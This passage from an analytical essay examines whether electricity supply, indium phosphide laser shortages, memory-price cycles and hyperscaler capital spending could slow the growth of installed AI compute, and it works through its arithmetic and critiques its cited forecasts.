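- **Better settings for backup equipment.** PJM says the data centres that left the grid in July were too sensitive to voltage. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, describes a proposal to base North American requirements on a Texas rule that makes large loads stay connected through brief faults.

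Batteries need power transistors too, but ordinary silicon ones are often good enough. A shortage of the best transistors would therefore make some sites bulkier or less efficient, but it would be unlikely to leave many sites without power.

### Will electricity limit AI growth?

Epoch AI thinks US electricity supply will probably keep up with data centres. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay for power that is expensive but quick to install. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines. Ostrovsky also notes that the US grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours of full shutdown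 a year.

Companies are already bypassing the grid by arranging to generate power on site. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity in 2026, and that Google is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one site and 900 megawatts of fuel cells at another. On-site power helps explain how large AI sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds, while new power plants wait 55 months for a grid connection.

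But leaving the grid makes load swings harder to handle. A swing of 120 megawatts was about 0.1% of PJM's demand on the morning of 22 July, but it is 12% of the capacity of a one-gigawatt plant that serves a single data centre. The author's case for smoothing equipment is therefore strongest at off-grid sites, which don't need a grid operator's permission.

Delays in connecting sites to power reduce the amount of installed compute, but they slow its growth only while the delays are getting longer. If installed compute was growing 2.5× a year and every site opened three months late, there would be about 20% less of it at any given date, and it would still grow 2.5× a year.

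Later in the decade, the quantity of electricity is a bigger worry. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. For installed compute to grow 2.5× a year, power must then grow

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8× a year

If half of the 30 gigawatts was in the United States, American AI data centres would need about 270 gigawatts by the end of 2030 at 1.8× growth a year. Ostrovsky projects 100, which is close to the average consumption of all US industry in 2025. Growth from 15 to 100 gigawatts in five years is about 1.46× a year, enough for compute to grow only about 2× a year. So the grid could supply all the electricity Epoch AI projects and still not support Epoch's compute trend, unless efficiency improves faster or a larger share of data centres is built abroad.

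Others are less confident than Epoch AI. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports Goldman Sachs's warning that the US grid is becoming the biggest bottleneck for AI. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, expects the crisis in the 2030s, as US AI data centres grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 and 500 in 2035. Horton's figure for 2025 looks too low compared with Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts worldwide. Capacity that started at 100 gigawatts in 2030 and grew at Horton's rate, tenfold every five years, would reach 500 around the middle of 2034.

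### Lasers and indium phosphide

AI data centres send data between distant racks as light through glass fibre. A transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back. Silicon is very poor at emitting light, so the transceiver's lasers need another material, usually indium phosphide (InP).

InP lasers are hard to make. Irrational Analysis, in *Coherent Lite Transceivers + AMD CPU Opportunity*, puts the normal yield at around 50%. Some lasers come out too weak or at the wrong wavelength, others behave erratically, and the brittle material often breaks during packaging. The wafers are also small, typically 2 to 4 inches in diameter compared with 12 for ordinary chips, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Xu's *InP Shortage Will Be Worse Than Memory* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A 4-inch wafer has a ninth of the area of a 12-inch one.

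A reader quotes the author as saying that AI takes only 25% of the world's DRAM but already takes 80% of its InP. The difference matters because AI companies can get more of a scarce part by outbidding other buyers. If total supply is fixed and AI's share is *s*, its use can grow by at most 1/*s*:

- for DRAM, 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 times
- for InP, 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times

If AI's demand doubles every year, diverting all the DRAM that now goes to other uses would cover two years of growth, while doing the same with InP would cover about four months. The DRAM figure is an upper limit, since phones and ordinary servers will still need some memory. The comparison is still sound, and it's the author's best argument that lasers could limit growth more than memory does.

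Supply can grow, though. JX Advanced Metals, a large Japanese maker of InP wafers, announced in June 2026 that it would spend ¥120 billion to raise its capacity to between 7 and 10 times its fiscal 2025 level within four years, or 1.6× to 1.8× a year. If the whole industry grew 1.7× a year while AI's demand doubled each year, displacing other users would cover AI's growing demand for about 16 months, instead of four with fixed supply. Raising yields from 50% to 75% would produce 50% more lasers from the same wafers, enough to cover another seven months of that demand growth.

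The market research firm LightCounting forecast in April 2026 that the shortage of transceivers would end by the close of the year. News since then has mostly pointed the other way:

- In June, Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, reported that Chinese export controls were delaying shipments and sending prices soaring.
- In July, the laser maker Lumentum was supplying about 30% less than its customers wanted, according to James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Xu adds that the gap had widened since the previous quarter.
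- In August, China had eased some of the controls, but Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, still described a severe shortage of wafers.
- On 26 November, Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, called InP "tightly constrained".

LightCounting's forecast covered finished transceivers, so it could still come true while InP stays scarce, but that looks unlikely with a month left. Lumentum's 30% figure probably overstates the gap, because its chief executive benefits from talk of strong demand and customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need.

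Easier export rules alone can't fix the problem. China produces over 70% of the world's newly mined indium but only about 10% of finished InP wafers, according to *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026). The harder step is growing good crystals and cutting them into wafers that laser makers will accept.

Data-centre designers can also use fewer lasers. Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts next to the switch chip and feeds them from a smaller number of stronger lasers. Xu reports Nvidia's claim that this cuts lasers per port by a factor of four. The saving in InP is smaller, because a stronger laser needs a larger piece of it. Copper can replace light over short distances, and the author saw a Marvell cable that works at up to 9 metres, enough to reach nearby racks. Moving memory out of the accelerator and linking it by light, as the author proposes, would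 increase the need for lasers, because matching the bandwidth of eight HBM4 stacks would take about 110 of the newest transceivers.

A shortage of lasers would probably leave data centres with fewer or slower links between racks before it reduced accelerator sales. Large training runs would suffer most, because they spread over many racks and lose utilisation when chips wait for each other. A model that fits in one rack can serve users with only copper links between its chips. Shipments of AI chips kept growing fast through the third quarter of 2026 despite the laser shortage, so any effect on installed compute has been small so far. Shipment figures would not show lower utilisation, however.

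## Could a fall in spending slow the growth?

AI companies have got through the shortages so far largely by paying more for scarce parts. Irrational Analysis expects the boom in one of those parts, memory, to end badly. After years of warning against the shares of DRAM makers, it partly changed its view in May 2026 and expected them to double or triple, peaking in November 2027 or later. It also expected a fall of at least 70% from that peak at some point in the next three to ten years, which would leave even shares that had tripled at least 10% below where they began.

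This forecast is about memory shares and gives no figure for hyperscaler capex. A crash in those shares could accompany faster or slower growth in AI compute, depending on the cause. If memory makers make too much memory, AI chips get cheaper and each dollar buys more compute, but if AI companies cut their orders, factories build fewer chips.

### How memory booms end

The author's main evidence comes from Micron's calls with stock analysts since June 2017. In June 2018, with the shares at $60, an analyst asked whether this boom was different. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra answered yes, in the author's paraphrase. Six months later the shares were at $32. They reached $94 in December 2021, after a pandemic rush to buy computers, and had fallen to $50 by the following September. Micron was cutting production by then, at first by about 5%, then by 20% in December 2022 and 30% in June 2023.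 Samsung, which wanted a larger market share, made no cuts in 2022.

These prices give two falls of about 47%, well short of 70%. The prices come from the dates of the calls and miss the peaks and troughs, so the full falls were somewhat larger. The author expects this cycle to be the longest ever, with a dramatic end to match. That may be right, but the history in the post doesn't support 70% in particular.

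A short video from the investment firm Coatue changed the author's mind about the timing. It convinced the author that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are a lasting new source of demand, whereas pandemic buyers had only bought early what they would have needed later. A reader replied under the post that lasting demand has never prevented a bust. In every earlier cycle, the reader argued, demand was real and growing, but prices crashed because manufacturers raced to meet it and built too much. The reader's explanation of why booms end is better, and the author largely accepts it, having also predicted an overbuild "just like always".

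Fortune (2026) quotes Willy Shih of Harvard Business School making the same argument about the past 60 years of memory cycles. New factories from the main memory makers should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, so a glut could begin close to the author's earliest date for the top. Both of the busts above came after the number of DRAM makers had fallen from about 20 to three, which happened by 2016 according to the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, even though some investors hoped that a market with fewer companies would be more disciplined.

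New contracts might limit how far memory prices fall in the next glut. Fortune (2026) describes Micron agreements with a price ceiling near spring 2026 levels and a price floor. Micron's management says even the floor would give it a higher gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) than its best quarter in any earlier cycle, when the margin was in the low 60s percent. If the floors hold, AI companies will benefit less when memory prices fall. But the floors have not yet been through a glut, and a customer who could buy elsewhere at half the contract price would push hard to renegotiate.

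Irrational Analysis has a poor record of timing DRAM prices. In *2025 Irrational Ideas* (2024), the author warned that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could cause a downturn by itself, expected prices of ordinary DRAM to fall meaningfully in the first half of 2025, and told investors to stop expecting HBM production to cause a shortage of ordinary DRAM. That shortage came, as the author concedes in the May 2026 post. Contrary Research dates the price rises to autumn 2025, when Micron raised prices by 30%. By early 2026 some DRAM products cost nearly twice as much as a year before, and average prices had passed the highest scenario that analysts had modelled, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). The 18-month estimate is best read as a guess. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) also thought in February that the peak was far off, though they sell a memory forecasting model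 and gain from interest in the subject.

### Would memory makers profit from tripling supply?

Irrational Analysis argues that even the memory makers would gain if ordinary DRAM replaced HBM. In this scenario supply triples, gross margins fall from 80% to 60%, and profit rises to 2.25 times its old level:

3 × 60% ÷ 80% = 2.25

The calculation assumes that revenue triples, which requires each gigabyte to sell at the old price. At that price, the margin can fall to 60% only if the cost of making a gigabyte doubles. But manufacturers would drop HBM because ordinary memory is cheaper to make, so if margins fall, the cause will almost certainly be lower prices.

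The table sets today's price at 100 per gigabyte and today's volume at one gigabyte.

| Case | Volume | Price per GB | Cost per GB | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 80% margin | 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Author's claim, 60% margin | 3 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 180 |
| Cost per GB unchanged, 60% margin | 3 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 90 |
| Total cost unchanged, 60% margin | 3 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 50 | 30 |

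If the cost per gigabyte stays the same, the price halves and profit rises by only about 12%. The last row fits the author's scenario best because the same wafers yield three times as many gigabytes, which triples supply. Total costs barely change, and at a 60% margin, profit falls by more than 60%.

So memory makers have little reason to lead the move away from HBM and some reason to resist it. Their customers have a strong reason to want the move, because they would pay between a sixth and a half of today's price per gigabyte. If it happens, Nvidia and the hyperscalers will probably have to force it.

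### Why suppliers hold back

Hyperscalers have offered to help pay for new memory factories, but the memory makers have not accepted. Irrational Analysis attributes this to the last price war. In September 2023 Micron was forecasting negative gross margins, meaning it expected to sell memory for less than it cost to make. A customer's subsidy makes a factory cheaper to build, but the factory's output still lowers the price of the other memory its owner sells.

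The memory makers' investment plans for 2026 are small beside what their customers spend. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce of $20 billion for Samsung, $20.5 billion for SK Hynix and $13.5 billion for Micron, or $54 billion in all. Amazon spent $54.2 billion on capex in a single quarter, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. Most of the memory makers' money is going into HBM4 equipment and newer processes rather than new factory space, so TrendForce expects the number of bits they produce to grow by only about 15%.

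TSMC has similar reasons to fear idle factories. It pays for buildings and machines years before they earn anything, and they keep losing value if customers cancel. But if TSMC builds too little, most of the loss falls on the AI companies that have to wait for chips.

There is a good case that these suppliers are too cautious. At an 80% margin, a gigabyte that costs 20 to make sells for 100, so making one more is profitable on average if the chance of selling it at that price is above 20%. Large buyers are also committing years ahead to buy certain volumes, and price floors like Micron's move some of the risk onto those buyers.

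But that calculation ignores how extra supply affects prices. If 10% more memory lowered prices by 20%, the industry's revenue would fall by 12% (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) while its costs rose. With only three large makers, each has a reason to limit supply even when it is sure it can sell everything it makes. This caution can be profitable for the makers while leaving AI companies with much less compute.

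The chip shortage also partly protects AI growth from a fall in spending. While customers are waiting for chips, a drop in orders shortens the queue before it reduces shipments. If buyers want 20% more chips than factories can make, they could cut their orders by a sixth and factories would still sell everything.

### How much are the hyperscalers spending?

Morgan Stanley Research expects the five largest US technology companies to raise their capex from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to E*TRADE. Moody's forecast for 2027 is lower, at close to $1 trillion for US hyperscalers.

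Spending doesn't grow fast enough in either forecast to keep AI compute growing at its recent rate. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute sold each year can grow 2.5× annually only if spending on chips grows about 1.7×. Morgan Stanley's figures have capex growing 1.5× in 2027 and 1.17× in 2028. If chips keep the same share of capex and compute per dollar improves at its usual 1.49× a year, the compute that buyers add would grow about 2.2× in 2027 and 1.7× in 2028, so growth would slow even without a fall in spending. Some of the extra spending also goes to higher prices rather than more compute. Borecraft notes that Meta cited higher component prices when it raised its 2026 capex range to between $125 billion and $145 billion.

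Irrational Analysis has long worried about a fall in spending. *Hot Chips 2024* objected to a talk in which Trevor Cai of OpenAI used solar power as an example of growth that kept beating forecasts. It argued that solar grew because Chinese state policy encouraged uneconomic factories, which then sold panels below cost. It also argued that AI could end in a similar glut of compute if the new data centres produced only ten similar chatbots with little demand for them. Irrational Analysis expected the bubble to grow much larger first, but gave no date or amount. A year later, *Hot Chips 2025* made no forecast of total AI spending.

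Solar power is a strange example to use as a warning that growth in compute will slow. The glut hurt panel makers and their investors, but it made panels cheap, and the world kept installing more of them every year.

Demand has also grown a lot since 2024. Amazon's cloud business grew 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in 18 quarters, and its AI revenue passed $25 billion a year, according to theCUBE Research. It is less clear that revenue justifies the spending. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares rough estimates of $40 billion to $60 billion in direct AI revenue in 2025 with about $300 billion of AI capex, and perhaps $80 billion to $120 billion in 2026 with $450 billion.

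The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets one year's revenue against equipment that lasts for several. Spread over five years, the capex of 2025 and 2026 together comes to $150 billion a year. That is still more than the revenue estimate for 2026, and it excludes electricity, staff and interest. The spending makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing fast.

Some of that revenue also starts out as the hyperscalers' own money. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble*, a highly sceptical account, points out that Google has put $10 billion into Anthropic, with up to $30 billion more to come, and that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI developers spend part of this money on computing from the same companies. People do use the models, so the demand isn't fake, but if investors lost confidence, the hyperscalers could lose revenue just as funding became harder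 to get. Companies that borrow to buy chips would be hurt first, because they depend on lenders to keep lending and have less profit to fall back on.

### The July fall in chip stocks

Chip investors lost some confidence in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares reached a record in June and sank in July, when competition from Chinese open-source models added to the worry. By 27 July the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was 21% below its peak, after more than doubling over the previous year. Dick Capital (2026), in *Macro Memo*, also blamed the fall on growing Chinese competition in memory chips and on Asian investors who had bought with borrowed money.

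The July fall in share prices had no visible effect on deliveries, which kept growing fast through the third quarter. This is only weak evidence that orders held up, because buyers order chips many months ahead and any cut would show up in deliveries later. Share prices can also fall without shipments falling, because they follow expected profits, which can drop sharply while chip makers ship as many chips as before.

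### What a fall in spending would do

If spending and chip prices both fall 30%, the number of chips bought doesn't change. A price cut of that size is plausible if memory prices crash. *Hot Chips 2024* puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70% to 80%. At 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make, and about $16 of that is memory, by Epoch AI's estimate. Halving the price of memory would save $8. If Nvidia kept its margin at 75%, it would then charge about 32% less.

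Lower prices won't necessarily offset the whole fall in spending, though. In the last memory bust, Micron's prices dropped below its costs, and it still cut production by 30%. Capex also includes buildings and power equipment, and a memory glut would do little to make them cheaper.

Even if purchases collapse, the chips already in service keep working. Suppose buyers add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute in four successive years and retire none, which leaves 15 in service. If the trend continued, they would add 16 in the fifth year and installed compute would grow 107%. If they add only 4, it still grows 27%, from 15 to 19. An owner's bankruptcy would have little effect on the total, since someone else can buy the chips cheaply and run them.

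Returning to the old growth rate doesn't make up the lost growth. If purchases start doubling again from 4, they stay two years behind the old path. By the end of the seventh year, 43 units are in service instead of 127.

Real growth is a little faster than in this example. When installed compute grows 2.5× a year, chips bought in the past year make up 60% of it. If purchases then change by a factor *k*, installed compute grows by a factor of 1 + 0.6*k*. The table assumes that compute per dollar improves by the usual 1.49×, that there are no additional price cuts, and that no chips are retired.

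| Change in spending on chips | Purchases compared with the year before | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up 70% (recent trend) | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Up 25% | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| None | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| Down 30% | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Down 50% | 0.7× | 1.4× |

A 30% fall in spending would be a disaster for chip makers' shares, but installed compute would still grow by about 60% that year. The largest training runs could be affected more. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when IEEE ComSoc described their fundraising, and a developer in that position couldn't rent chips if it couldn't raise money, even if many chips were idle. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising, so they could benefit from the lower prices.

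A bust would also limit the supply of chips years later. Suppliers that already fear idle factories would postpone building new ones, and factories postponed in 2027 or 2028 would not be available around 2030. AI companies would have recovered their budgets by then, but would face another shortage of memory and processors.
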